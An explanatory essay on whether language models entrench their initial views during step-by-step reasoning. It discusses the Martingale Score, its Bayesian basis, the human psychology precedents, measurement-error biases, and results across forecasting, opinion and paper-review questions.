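# Do language models entrench their first views? Evidence from debate, political and forecasting questions

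## What it means for a language model to entrench a view

Belief entrenchment is a systematic tendency to revise a belief further in the direction it already leaned, regardless of the evidence. Psychologists have studied related habits in people for decades, and researchers have more recently looked for it in large language models. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn statistical patterns from very large bodies of text and produce answers a word or part of a word at a time. Many now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people consult them on questions whose answers can't be checked yet, such as election forecasts, or at all, such as moral disputes. If the reasoning mostly pushes an answer further in the direction it already leaned, users become more confident without getting more accurate answers.

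Suppose someone asks a model whether a city's new metro line will open by the end of the year. The answer starts with an estimate of 60%, then lists reasons to expect this: the tunnels are complete, the operator has hired drivers, and the mayor wants trains running before an election. It mentions that such projects usually run late, discounts this because the contractor has experience, and ends with an estimate of 75%.

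The model may be right to change its estimate, because a few minutes of working through a question can turn up a fact missing from the first guess. The change is a fault if the opening 60% already took the tunnels and the drivers into account, because the model then counts them twice, or if the opening figure determined which points the model listed. If the same model, starting at 40%, would have dwelt on late projects and missing safety certificates and closed at 25%, its reasoning has amplified a first guess and added no information about the metro.

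### The vocabulary

In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) work with expressed belief, which is the probability that a model's output gives to a claim. They leave aside whether a model can hold beliefs as people do. The output may state the probability as a number, or a reader may have to infer it from a phrase such as "very likely". The expressed belief before a stretch of reasoning or a piece of evidence is the prior (60% in the metro case), and the expressed belief afterwards is the posterior (75%). The update is the posterior minus the prior, here +15 percentage points. The posterior from one step is the prior for the next, so if the user now pastes in a news article, the new prior is 75%.

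Confidence is the distance of an expressed belief from 50%, so in the example it rises from 10 points to 25. A fall from 40% to 25% would raise it by exactly as much. (In studies of debate, confidence means the chance of winning that a debater states.)

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims prove true. A model is well calibrated at 75% if about 75 of every 100 claims it rates 75% likely turn out true. The Brier score measures accuracy as the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A 75% forecast that the metro line will open on time scores (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 if it does and 0.5625 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

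Reasoning that shifts a forecast without adding information can make it less accurate. If a model gives 60% to each of a hundred claims and 60 prove true, its forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.24. If such reasoning then raises every forecast to 75%, the average becomes 0.2625, which is worse than the 0.25 the model would get by saying 50% throughout.

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out step by step before it answers, like the list of points about the metro. Asking a model to "think step by step" is usually enough to produce one. A reasoning model is one trained to produce long chains of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that reach good answers. DeepSeek R1, from early 2025, is an example. A judge model is a second model that reads a text and assigns it a belief or a verdict. For example, a researcher might give the metro reasoning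 to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and get back 0.75.

### Three ways to read a belief off a model

At every step, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A researcher can phrase the question so that the next token should be "Yes" or "No" and take the probability of "Yes" as the model's belief. This gives a fine-grained measure without any extra text from the model. But it measures only how likely the next word is under one phrasing, and it can misstate the belief at the end of a chain of thought. Once the model has written that the line will probably open, "Yes" may be almost certain to follow, so the probability of "Yes" no longer reflects the doubt expressed by "probably".

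The researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, including those whose developers keep token probabilities private. But if the model states a figure of 60% at the outset, that figure stays in the text from which it continues, and the model may adjust its later reasoning to fit it. He and colleagues use neither method, because earlier work had found that both token probabilities and self-reported scores are often poorly calibrated.

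He and colleagues use a judge model instead, arguing that its reading is closer to what a user takes from the text. GPT-4o receives the question and the reasoning, divided into steps, and gives a probability between 0 and 1 for each step. They ask for the judge's own probability that the claim is true, as an independent observer who has seen the steps up to that point, rather than how likely the text makes the claim seem. A text that argues weakly for a confident conclusion may therefore get a low probability. The first probability is for a blank entry before any reasoning, so it may reflect the judge's leaning more than that of the model under study. The judge also has access to the whole list while filling in the early entries, so later steps can affect earlier probabilities.

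He and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4o, against other raters. Two people rated about 20 problems each, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. For three other models, which rated hundreds or thousands of problems, the correlations were between 0.75 and 0.78. He and colleagues conclude that judge bias is highly unlikely to explain their results, which seems to me a stronger claim than these correlations support.

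The correlations compare levels of belief across many problems, some plainly likely and others plainly unlikely. Raters can agree well on those levels and still disagree about the small step-to-step changes that make up an update. Models that share a leaning would also agree with one another.

### Faults that resemble entrenchment

Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological literature, describes confirmation bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to an existing belief, usually without awareness of doing so. A lawyer instructed to argue one side is doing something different, as is a model whose prompt assigns it a side in a debate. Confirmation bias concerns how particular items of evidence are handled, such as the quick dismissal of the point about late projects, whereas entrenchment is a pattern in where beliefs end up. The two often occur together,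 and He and colleagues treat entrenchment as a measurable proxy for confirmation bias, but either can occur without the other. A reasoner who collects only favourable points need not entrench if they then discount those points because the collection was one-sided. Entrenchment can also happen without any handling of evidence, when a reasoner just repeats the opening claim in stronger words.

A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy. A model that assigns its answers a 90% probability from beginning to end, and is right 70% of the time, is overconfident even though its update is zero.

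Anchoring means staying too close to a starting figure. If the evidence about the metro warrants 30% and the model moves only from 60% to 50%, it is anchored, but its update still goes against the prior. An entrenched model would move above 60%. The technical term is narrower than the everyday one, since a model that never changes its estimate would ordinarily be called stubborn but shows no entrenchment in this sense because it makes no updates.

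Sycophancy is movement towards the user's view. When the user already agrees with the model's first answer, sycophancy and entrenchment produce the same rise from 60% to 75%. A researcher can separate them by having the user express the opposite view. A sycophantic model then drops towards 40%, while an entrenching one still rises.

### The human precedent

In the best-known human experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, recruited 48 undergraduates, some in favour of the death penalty and some against. They showed the students two purported studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Each camp found the study on its own side more convincing, which is called biased assimilation. Each camp also reported that its views had become more extreme, which is called attitude polarization.

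Later work supports biased assimilation much better than polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation on two controversial issues, and polarization in people's self-reported changes in attitude to capital punishment. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) then used the death-penalty design in one of its three large survey experiments. An appendix to the published version (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes 118 participants who saw the same mixed evidence as the students in the 1979 study. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points towards capital punishment and opponents 3.1 points away from it, compared with 1.5 and 1.7 in the 1979 study.

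So the numbers replicate, but Guess and Coppock dispute how to interpret them. Participants reported how much their own attitudes had changed, and replications that measured attitudes before and after found no polarization. The 1979 design also lacked a control group. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different mixtures of evidence, average opinion either moved in the direction of the evidence or did not move. The corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* imply that switching from two studies against deterrence to two studies for it would move death penalty supporters 0.68 scale points towards greater support and opponents 0.23 points the same way. Neither of the estimates behind the opponents' figure is statistically significant, so opponents may hardly have moved, but there is no sign that they moved against the evidence.

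Other results fall between these. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, describe polarization after mixed evidence as real but infrequent. Taber and Lodge (2006) found that attitudes strengthened between two measurements, especially among people with strong priors and much political knowledge. He et al. point out that language models learn patterns of human reasoning from human text, which makes entrenchment in models plausible. But the human results are too mixed to replace measurements of the models themselves.

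A closer human parallel to a chain of thought is polarization through thinking alone, without new evidence. In one of the psychologist Abraham Tesser's early experiments, participants had either a likeable or a dislikeable partner, then either thought about that person or did a distracting task. Thinking made both favourable and unfavourable opinions more extreme. Tesser's 1978 explanation, as Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) summarize it, was that thinking about something leads people to make their ideas about it more consistent with their overall evaluation. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, refer to repeated demonstrations of the effect. It may be small, and it seems to depend on the kind of thinking. Min (2005), in *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification*,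 found slight polarization from mere thought and slight depolarization when people analysed their reasons.

Nickerson's review also includes evidence that the order of information can affect people's judgements. In one experiment, people watched a sequence of coloured chips and judged which of two urns it came from. The first 30 draws favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other. The evidence was balanced by the end, but participants still tended to prefer the urn that the early draws had indicated. Nickerson also reports that people can give reasons against their own position when asked, though most do not do so spontaneously. Having to give such reasons has sometimes reduced overconfidence without removing it.

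### Why one example cannot show entrenchment

The metro answer rose from 60% to 75%, but the change alone doesn't show whether it should have, since the supporting points may have been sound and new. The outcome doesn't settle this either, because the line could open on time even if the reasoning was poor, or late even if it was good. Guess and Coppock face a similar problem in studying people. They can't observe the same person both with and without a piece of information, so they estimate averages over groups.

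The same remedy works for models. Suppose a model begins at 60% on each of a hundred different questions. A sound reasoner will change its answer on many of them, perhaps rising to 75% on fifty and falling to 45% on the other fifty, which leaves the average at 60%. An entrenching reasoner might rise to 75% on eighty and fall to 45% on twenty, which raises the average to 69%. Any single rise can look the same for both reasoners.

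The test also needs questions on which the model starts below 50%. A model with a general bias towards "yes" would move up from both 40% and 60%, whereas an entrenching model would move down from 40% and up from 60%. The Martingale Score, from He and colleagues, reduces this comparison to a single number.

Even if a model consistently becomes more confident in its first views across many questions, the change may improve its forecasts. If claims it initially rates at 60% prove true 75% of the time, raising those estimates to 75% makes them more accurate because they were too low at first. Distinguishing this from harmful entrenchment requires knowing the outcomes, which eventually become available for forecasting questions but not for moral ones.

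## Why a rational reasoner's change of mind cannot be predicted

Anyone who expects to be more confident of a claim tomorrow should be more confident of it today. If a reasoner at 60% knows that an hour's thought will on average leave them at 75%, they already have reason to move to 75%, and after that they should expect no further rise. In probability theory, a rational reasoner's expected posterior equals the prior. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and He and colleagues built their score on it.

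### The property and its proof

Take a claim C that is either true or false. The reasoner is about to learn which one of several things has happened: e₁, e₂ and so on. Bayes' rule gives the posterior in each case:

P(C | eᵢ) = P(C and eᵢ) ÷ P(eᵢ)

The expected posterior is the sum of these figures, each multiplied by the probability of its case, P(eᵢ). The multiplication cancels the division, which leaves P(C and e₁) + P(C and e₂) + … Exactly one of the cases must occur, so this sum covers every way C can be true and equals P(C), the prior.

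Suppose the reasoner thinks there is a 60% chance that the metro line will open on time, and is about to find out whether it has its safety certificate. Lines that open on time have the certificate by this stage 90% of the time, and late ones 30% of the time. The chance of finding a certificate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. If there is one, the posterior is 0.54 ÷ 0.66, or about 82%. If there isn't, it is 0.06 ÷ 0.34, or about 18%. The average, 0.66 × 0.82 + 0.34 × 0.18, is about 60%, the same as the starting probability.

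In this example the reasoner will probably move up, since the certificate is more likely to exist than not. He and colleagues informally describe the direction of updates as unpredictable, which is slightly too strong. A rational reasoner can expect a likely small rise and an unlikely large fall, because only the average change has to be zero. A test that counted rises and falls would therefore wrongly label some rational reasoners irrational. He and colleagues considered a version that used only the direction of each update, but rejected it because it ignored the size of the updates and gave results that seemed random.

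A reasoner who breaks the rule can lose money. Suppose the entrenching reasoner, whose hundred answers all began at 60% and ended at 69% on average, trades tickets that each pay $1 if a claim is true, using their own probabilities as prices. Before thinking, they sell one ticket on each claim, for $60 in total. Afterwards they buy the same tickets back for $69. They lose $9 whichever claims turn out to be true, and anyone who knew about the drift could gain that $9 by taking the other side of the trades.

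The property also holds along a whole sequence of updates. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) applies it to a patient's estimated risk as test results come in. Given everything known so far, the expected next estimate equals the current one, so a result that raises the estimate gives no reason to expect a further rise. The paper calls this an idealization because the risks that doctors estimate only approximate the true conditional probabilities. The sequential property is also stronger than the one He and colleagues test, which is whether the prior alone predicts the update. A model could pass their test even if the topic of the question or the direction of its previous update predicted its next one.

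### The reasoner's expectations and the researcher's average

The proof averages over all the evidence that might turn up, using the reasoner's own probabilities, while a researcher can only average over the evidence that actually turned up. The two averages agree if each kind of evidence turns up as often as the reasoner expected. Otherwise they can differ a great deal.

Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, works out how much. He imagines an analyst who sees the priors and posteriors of many identical people but doesn't know what evidence they expected to receive. In his example, everyone starts at 50% on some claim. A quarter of them then rise to 80% and the rest become certain it is true, so the average belief rises to 95%. Everyone may still have applied Bayes' rule correctly. They could have given a probability of about 44% to a third kind of signal, one that would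 have proved the claim false. Nobody received that signal, so everyone was right to become more confident.

The example generalizes. Molavi proves that if there are finitely many possibilities, each with a nonzero prior probability, any pattern of posteriors is consistent with Bayes' rule. The martingale property is an exact test of Bayesian updating only if people also have correct beliefs about how often each kind of evidence occurs. He et al. omit this condition when they cite Molavi for the claim that the property is "the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality". In a later version of the work, *Misspecified Bayesianism* (2025), Molavi concludes that testing for Bayesian updating may not be feasible in many settings.

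This matters less for the study of language models than it might seem, because a model that keeps expecting refutations that never arrive is making a mistake that users would want to know about, even if it calculates each update correctly. But we cannot tell from a violation of the property which mistake the model has made. It may be mishandling evidence, as the term "confirmation bias" suggests, or handling it properly but with a poor idea of what evidence to expect.

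### Thinking without new evidence

The proof assumes that the reasoner learns something. A chain of thought adds no outside information, and He and colleagues say they study only this internal kind of reasoning, so it isn't obvious that the property applies.

Taken strictly, standard probability theory implies that a perfect reasoner would learn nothing by thinking. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and the laws of probability then require a perfect reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Unlike any person or machine, such a reasoner would have worked out every consequence of what it knew before it started thinking. Its posterior after an hour's thought would therefore equal its prior on every question, and any update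 would be a fault.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of uncertainty. Someone may be unsure what a computer will print because they haven't seen its input, and only observation can help with that. Or they may know the program and the input but not have had time to work out the result. This second kind is logical uncertainty, and thinking alone can and should change their beliefs. Most practical questions involve both kinds. A model reasoning about the metro can't observe the tunnels, but it can work out what the facts it already has imply about the opening date.

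One argument for extending the martingale property to such cases uses the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It holds that if you suppose your future probability for a claim will be some number, your present probability on that supposition should be the same number. Averaging over your possible future probabilities gives the martingale property again, and the principle doesn't require the change in probability to come from new evidence.

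The principle is known to fail when people have good reason to distrust their future opinions. For example, someone who knows that three drinks will convince them they can drive safely shouldn't believe it now. People should defer to their later opinions only if they will then know at least as much and reason at least as well as they do now. So if a model's first answers predictably differ from its later ones, the first answers may neglect something that a quick judgement could have taken into account, or the later ones may not deserve deference.

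*Logical Induction* derives a similar rule in a different way. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true. They require that no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and risks only a limited sum can make unlimited profits from these prices. If the reasoner's probabilities for some recognizable family of statements always rose after more thought, a trader could keep profiting by buying early and selling late. From their requirement, they prove the "No Expected Net Update" theorem, which states that the reasoner's probability for a statement today comes to match its own expectation of the probability it will give after more computation.

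The match is guaranteed only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues warn that their algorithm may take a very long time to reach it and is impractical to run. The theorem permits a drift of any size on any particular day. It describes a reasoner that can learn from a long record of its own changes of mind, and a model answering one question does not have such a record available.

An earlier test on language models also involves no new evidence. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, consider a model that has seen data in its prompt and must predict later data. For example, after seeing ten tosses of a coin, its forecast for the eleventh toss should equal its forecast for the twentieth. If the model invents the tosses in between, its forecasts should stay the same on average, because invented tosses contain no information about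 the coin. He and colleagues cite this work as evidence that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian. The test by He and colleagues differs because reasoning can contain real information, namely consequences the model had not yet drawn.

For pure thinking, the property is therefore a standard that a reasoner can learn to meet, and a single chain of thought can violate it without contradicting itself. A developer with records of hundreds of chains has information that a single answer lacks. If answers that start at 60% reliably end at 69%, the developer can raise the first figures or discount the last ones. Either way, the model has been giving worse probabilities than it could have.

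### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues turn the property into a number by regression. Each update becomes a point on a graph, with the prior on the horizontal axis and the update on the vertical axis. They then fit the straight line that minimizes the squared vertical distances to the points:

update = M × prior + c + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and c is a constant. Written out, with b for the prior, Δb for the update and a bar for an average over the sample:

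M = Σ(Δb − Δb̄)(b − b̄) ÷ Σ(b − b̄)²

The martingale property implies a slope of zero, provided the priors are not all identical. In a very large sample, the formula becomes the covariance of Δb and b divided by the variance of b. The covariance equals E[Δb × b] − E[Δb] × E[b], where E stands for an average. By this property, updates average zero among all questions with the same prior, so they also average zero over the whole set, and the second term is zero. Among questions with a prior of 0.3, for example, the average of Δb × b is 0.3 times zero. The same holds at every other prior, so the first term is zero too. In a finite sample, M will vary around zero, and He and colleagues use a t-test to decide whether it is further from zero than chance would explain.

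Four questions are enough to show the calculation:

| Prior | Posterior | Update | Prior minus its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | −0.03 | −0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | +0.01 | +0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | +0.03 | +0.3 |

The updates average zero. Multiplying the last two columns row by row and adding the products gives 0.009 + 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.009 = 0.02. The squares of the values in the last column add up to 0.20. M is 0.02 ÷ 0.20 = 0.10, so a prior 10 points higher goes with an update 1 point higher.

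The scores of He and colleagues describe a single step of reasoning, so even a small slope can have a large effect over several steps. The fitted line crosses zero at some prior, here 0.5, which can be called the balance point. On average, an answer at the balance point stays there, and an answer anywhere else moves away from it, its distance growing by a factor of 1 + M at each step. If M stays at 0.1 and the balance point doesn't move, five steps multiply the distance by 1.1⁵, or about 1.6. On average, an answer that starts at 60% then reaches 66%, and one that starts at 80% reaches 98%. An answer that starts at 90% would pass 100%, so the slope can't stay constant all the way to the ends of the scale.

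A positive score is stronger evidence of irrationality than a zero score is of rationality, because a straight-line fit can miss a pattern. Suppose answers at 60% go to 68% and answers at 40% go to 32%, while answers at 90% fall to 88% and answers at 10% rise to 12%. Each update is predictable from the prior, but if there are equal numbers of answers at each of the four priors, M is exactly zero.

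### What a positive score does not prove

A model can have a positive M and still lose confidence in answers it thought likely. A positive M means that beliefs move away from a balance point, which the data determine and which need not be 50%. If M is 0.10 and the balance point is 80%, an answer at 70% falls to 69% and one at 60% falls to 58%. A model that adds five points to every answer becomes more confident of everything it already thought likely, but its M is zero because the constant c absorbs a uniform shift. That shift also violates the martingale property, so a researcher should check the average update as well as M.

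Confidence also rises in perfectly rational reasoning. Imagine a reasoner at 50% who is about to learn something that will move them to either 80% or 20%, with equal chances. They are certain to end up more confident, but they can't predict in which direction, and their expected update is zero.

A harder problem is that M can be very high even when reasoning only corrects first answers that were too close to 50%. Suppose that claims a model first rates at 60% come true 70% of the time, and those it rates at 40% come true 30% of the time. If its reasoning then moves the 60% ratings to 70% and the 40% ratings to 30%, the Brier score improves from 0.22 to 0.21, the best possible without a way to distinguish between claims in the same group. The updates run from −0.1 to +0.1 as the prior goes from 0.4 to 0.6, so M is 1.0, ten times the value in the table.

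In He and colleagues' procedure, this could happen at the first step in particular. The judge model assigns the opening probability to a blank entry representing the state before any reasoning, and may put it near 50% just because the entry contains no argument. He and colleagues compare their scores with accuracy on forecasting questions, where reasoning that only corrected first answers that were too close to 50% would improve the forecasts, but they cannot make this comparison for moral questions.

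Distrust can also raise M. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) considers a reasoner who suspects that a signal may not come from its stated source, and gives a formula for how far their average posterior then departs from the prior. Suppose a source reports "yes" for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and a reader thinks there is an even chance that each report is a coin toss. At a well-calibrated prior of 80%, this reader expects a "yes" 59% of the time, but it comes 68% of the time. A "yes" takes them to 88% and a "no" to 68%, so their average posterior is nearly 82%. From a prior of 20%, it is about 18%. With the four priors in the table, M comes to about 0.06. The reader gives too little weight to every report but still moves, on average, further in the direction they already leaned, because reports that agree with them come more often than they expect.

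The choice of questions can have the same effect. If someone collects only questions on which the favourite won, a flawless reasoner's beliefs will rise when they are above 50% and fall when they are below it, which is the pattern M detects. A hundred questions that all depend on one election cause a milder version of this problem, because the result moves them all together. An ordinary t-test that treats them as a hundred separate pieces of evidence will overstate the certainty of M.

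### How measurement error biases the score

Researchers have to estimate a model's belief from a judge model's reading or the model's own stated figure, and these estimates contain errors. Suppose the prior is measured as 65% when the output expresses 60%, and the posterior is correctly measured as 60%. The model appears to have lowered its estimate, although it has not changed. If the prior is measured too low, the model appears to have raised its estimate. Errors in measuring the prior therefore create false movement back towards the middle, which lowers M.

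The size of the effect is easy to derive. Let e be the error in the prior and e′ the error in the posterior, both zero on average, unrelated to the beliefs and to each other, and with variance σ². The observed prior is b + e, and the observed update is Δb + e′ − e. The error e enters the first with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign, so it subtracts σ² from their covariance, and it adds σ² to the variance of the prior:

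observed M = (Cov(Δb, b) − σ²) ÷ (Var(b) + σ²)

For a perfect reasoner the covariance is zero, so the observed M is −σ² ÷ (Var(b) + σ²). If the true priors have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the errors have one of 0.05, this is −0.0025 ÷ 0.065, or about −0.04. With the same standard deviations, a model whose true M is 0.10 has an observed M of 0.058, and one whose true M is 0.04 has an observed M of zero. Error in the posterior only adds scatter. Independent noise makes entrenchment look smaller than it is, and it can make a rational reasoner appear to overreact.

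Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, point out that He and colleagues do not mention this bias. They demonstrate it with a simulated reasoner that searches for a hidden combination of components, receives noisy scores for its guesses, and updates exactly by Bayes' rule. After they added reading errors about as large as those they estimated for their own judge model, the reasoner's M was −0.035 in 300 simulated searches, close to the −0.040 that the formula predicts.

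Their remedy requires a third reading. They replace the prior in the regression with the reading from one step earlier, which is related to the true prior but contains a different error:

corrected M = Cov(update, earlier reading) ÷ Cov(prior, earlier reading)

This correction gave +0.002 for the simulated reasoner, with a confidence interval that included zero. Errors can't be symmetrical near 0% and 100%, because a reading there has room to go wrong in only one direction, but the correction also worked in a version of the simulation with many beliefs near these limits.

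This assumes that each reading has its own error. If a judge misunderstands a question and rates the claim 10 points too high both before and after the reasoning, the error cancels in the subtraction, so the update is correct and a perfect reasoner scores zero, as they should. The shared error still spreads out the observed priors, which pulls a true M of 0.10 towards zero but can't change its sign. When errors are partly shared, only the unshared part biases M downward.

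Akke and colleagues had their judge rate each round of experiments separately, which makes independent errors plausible. Because the judge in He and colleagues' study gives the probabilities for a whole chain of thought in one reply, its errors are probably more alike from step to step. The downward bias should therefore be smaller than the formula suggests.

However, rating every step in a single reply could also bias the score in the other direction, because the judge can see the later steps while it rates the earlier ones. Suppose it shifts each prior a fifth of the way towards the posterior, and that true updates have a standard deviation of 10 points. Priors are then slightly too high before a rise and slightly too low before a fall. If priors are as spread out as before, a perfect reasoner scores about +0.025. A judge that rated each step before seeing the next would avoid this bias.

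### A second test: excess movement

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used the same property to devise another test, which Akke and colleagues use alongside M. The test compares how much a belief moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the square of the update. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability, so it falls from 0.25 at 50% to zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational reasoner, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

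To prove this, let p be the prior and q the posterior. The expected movement is E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − 2p × E[q] + p², and the expected fall in uncertainty is (p − p²) − (E[q] − E[q²]). Since E[q] = p, both simplify to E[q²] − p².

For the reasoner who goes from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, movement equals the fall in uncertainty. The movement is 0.3² = 0.09 in both cases, and uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which is also 0.09. A rational reasoner who starts from 50% therefore has an expected total movement of at most 0.25, however many times they update. Each swing between 40% and 60% adds 0.04, so a model that has swung back and forth twenty times has almost certainly been overreacting.

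Excess movement is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty, averaged over many updates. It is positive when beliefs move more than their gain in certainty justifies, which indicates overreaction, and negative when they become more certain with too little movement, which indicates entrenchment. In the four-question table, the average movement is 0.0005 and the average fall in uncertainty is 0.0105, so the excess is −0.010.

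The two tests are more closely related than their descriptions suggest. For a single update, the excess equals −2 × (p − 0.5) × (q − p), which is negative whenever a belief above 50% rises or a belief below 50% falls. M measures the same kind of association between position and movement, but relative to the average prior instead of 50%. When the priors average 50%, as in the table, the excess is exactly −2 × M × the variance of the priors, which gives −2 × 0.10 × 0.05 = −0.010. Agreement between the tests is therefore weak confirmation of either. Excess movement does detect some things that M misses, such as a uniform upward shift in answers that were already above 50%. But an underconfident prior can mislead it just as easily, because moving well-founded answers from 60% to 70% also produces a negative figure.

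Noise affects this measure in the same direction as M. A reading error looks like movement away and back, which adds 2σ² to the movement at every step, while the errors in the two uncertainty figures cancel on average. With errors of 0.05, this adds 0.005, enough to hide half of the entrenchment in the table. Akke and colleagues estimate the noise from reversals, because a reading that is too high shows up as a rise followed by a fall, whereas a rational reasoner's real updates have no tendency to reverse. Subtracting this estimate reduced the simulated reasoner's excess from +0.024 to about zero. A model that overreacts will also tend to reverse itself, so the correction removes some real overreaction along with the noise, and what remains is probably an underestimate.

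## Reasoning compared across forecasting, opinion and paper-review questions

When He and colleagues introduced the Martingale Score, they used it to compare how models reason about future events, contested opinions and the merits of research papers. Models that reasoned step by step usually moved further in the direction they already leaned, more so on opinions than on forecasts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

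### The questions, models and prompts

The forecasting questions came from Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities for future events, and Polymarket, a market where people bet on them. To prevent models from recalling the answers, He and colleagues wanted events whose outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended. The opinion questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view they hold strongly and invite others to argue against it.

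For paper review, the researchers used submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews on OpenReview. The model acted as area chair, the official who weighs the reviewers' opinions. It received the abstract, the reviews and the authors' replies, and had to decide whether to accept the paper.

He et al. chose these domains using three conditions: models should not be able to answer from memory alone, there should be new evidence that could shift a belief, and the truth should become known later. The domains meet these conditions unevenly. No later outcome settles whether a ChangeMyView post is right. The forecasting models had only the question and what they already knew, because the study examined internal reasoning without any search for evidence. In paper review, by contrast, a model can work through the referees' objections one by one in its chain of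 thought, so an update may be a response to material in the prompt.

The six models were GPT-4o (OpenAI), R1 and V3 (DeepSeek), Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google), and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (Meta). Only R1 is a reasoning model. Each model was tested under three conditions, which differed in the system prompt (the standing instructions given before the question). One condition had no system prompt. In another, a "critical-thinking" prompt told the model to consider that it might be wrong and to be wary of reinforcing its existing beliefs. In the third, a "prior-conforming" prompt told it to argue only for its existing belief and to avoid any hint of the opposite view.

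Each model also used two reasoning methods. In the chain-of-thought runs, it reasoned step by step, leaving a blank line between steps so that the judge model could rate each one. In the debate runs, two copies of the model argued opposite sides. Three domains, six models, three prompts and two methods make 108 combinations, or cells, and each cell has its own value of M, calculated from more than 100 questions.

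### Scores under chain of thought

The average M under chain of thought was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. Of the 54 chain-of-thought cells, 51 were positive, and 48 of those were statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true scores were all zero, chance would produce one or two significant positive cells.

The 54 cells are not independent confirmations, because they share the same questions and the same judge, and a fault in either would affect all of them. Steps from one chain of thought also resemble each other more than steps from different chains, and He and colleagues do not describe adjusting their t-tests for this.

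The selection below gives the scores of four models without a system prompt. An asterisk marks a statistically significant score.

| Model | Forecasting, chain of thought | Forecasting, debate | ChangeMyView, chain of thought | ChangeMyView, debate | Paper review, chain of thought | Paper review, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.002 | −0.044 | +0.067* | +0.094 | +0.073* | +0.189* |
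| DeepSeek R1 | +0.021* | +0.056 | +0.050* | +0.085 | +0.068* | +0.037 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.076* | −0.020 | +0.121* | +0.097 | +0.101* | +0.088 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.018* | +0.010 | +0.104* | +0.110* | +0.082* | +0.175* |

The published table lists these as scores per step, so the bias may compound over a whole chain of thought. Over five steps, for example, an answer that starts 10 points from the balance point would end about 12 points away in forecasting and about 16 points away on ChangeMyView. But elsewhere in the paper, He and colleagues define the prior as the beginning of the output and the posterior as the end. If the scores describe whole chains, the bias doesn't compound, and the same answer would end only 10.4 points away in forecasting and 11 points away on ChangeMyView.

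The paper-review average of 0.086 should be 0.057. The higher figure matches the published cells only if every score counts as positive, but three of the eighteen are negative: −0.149 for DeepSeek V3, −0.086 for GPT-4o and −0.025 for Llama 4 Scout. All three come from the prior-conforming prompt, so averages for each prompt are more informative. The averages below use the published cells with their signs kept.

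| Average M under chain of thought | No system prompt | Critical-thinking | Prior-conforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

With no system prompt, opinion and paper-review questions both score about three times as high as forecasting questions. The difference between opinion and forecasting questions is the most consistent result in the study. For the same model and prompt, the score is higher on ChangeMyView than in forecasting in 35 of 36 comparisons, although He and colleagues write that it is always higher. The exception is DeepSeek R1 in debates under the critical-thinking prompt, which scores −0.062 on ChangeMyView and +0.012 in forecasting. Neither score is significant.

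In one version of their abstract, He and colleagues give forecasting as an example of a domain more prone to entrenchment and GPT-4o as an example of a model more prone to it. In their appendix, however, they rank forecasting as the least affected domain and find GPT-4o comparable to most other models. GPT-4o averages 0.070 across all its cells, while Llama 4 Maverick has the highest average, at 0.096. The abstract on the NeurIPS website omits both examples.

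### Debate lowers the score only for some questions

He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, but its effect on the score varies by domain. In forecasting, 15 of 18 cells are lower under debate than under chain of thought, and the average falls from 0.037 to −0.010. On ChangeMyView, the average falls to 0.072, although 8 of 18 cells rise. In paper review, 13 of 18 cells are higher under debate, and the average rises to 0.143, more than double the signed chain-of-thought figure. Across all three domains, the average is 0.068 under debate and 0.065 under chain of thought.

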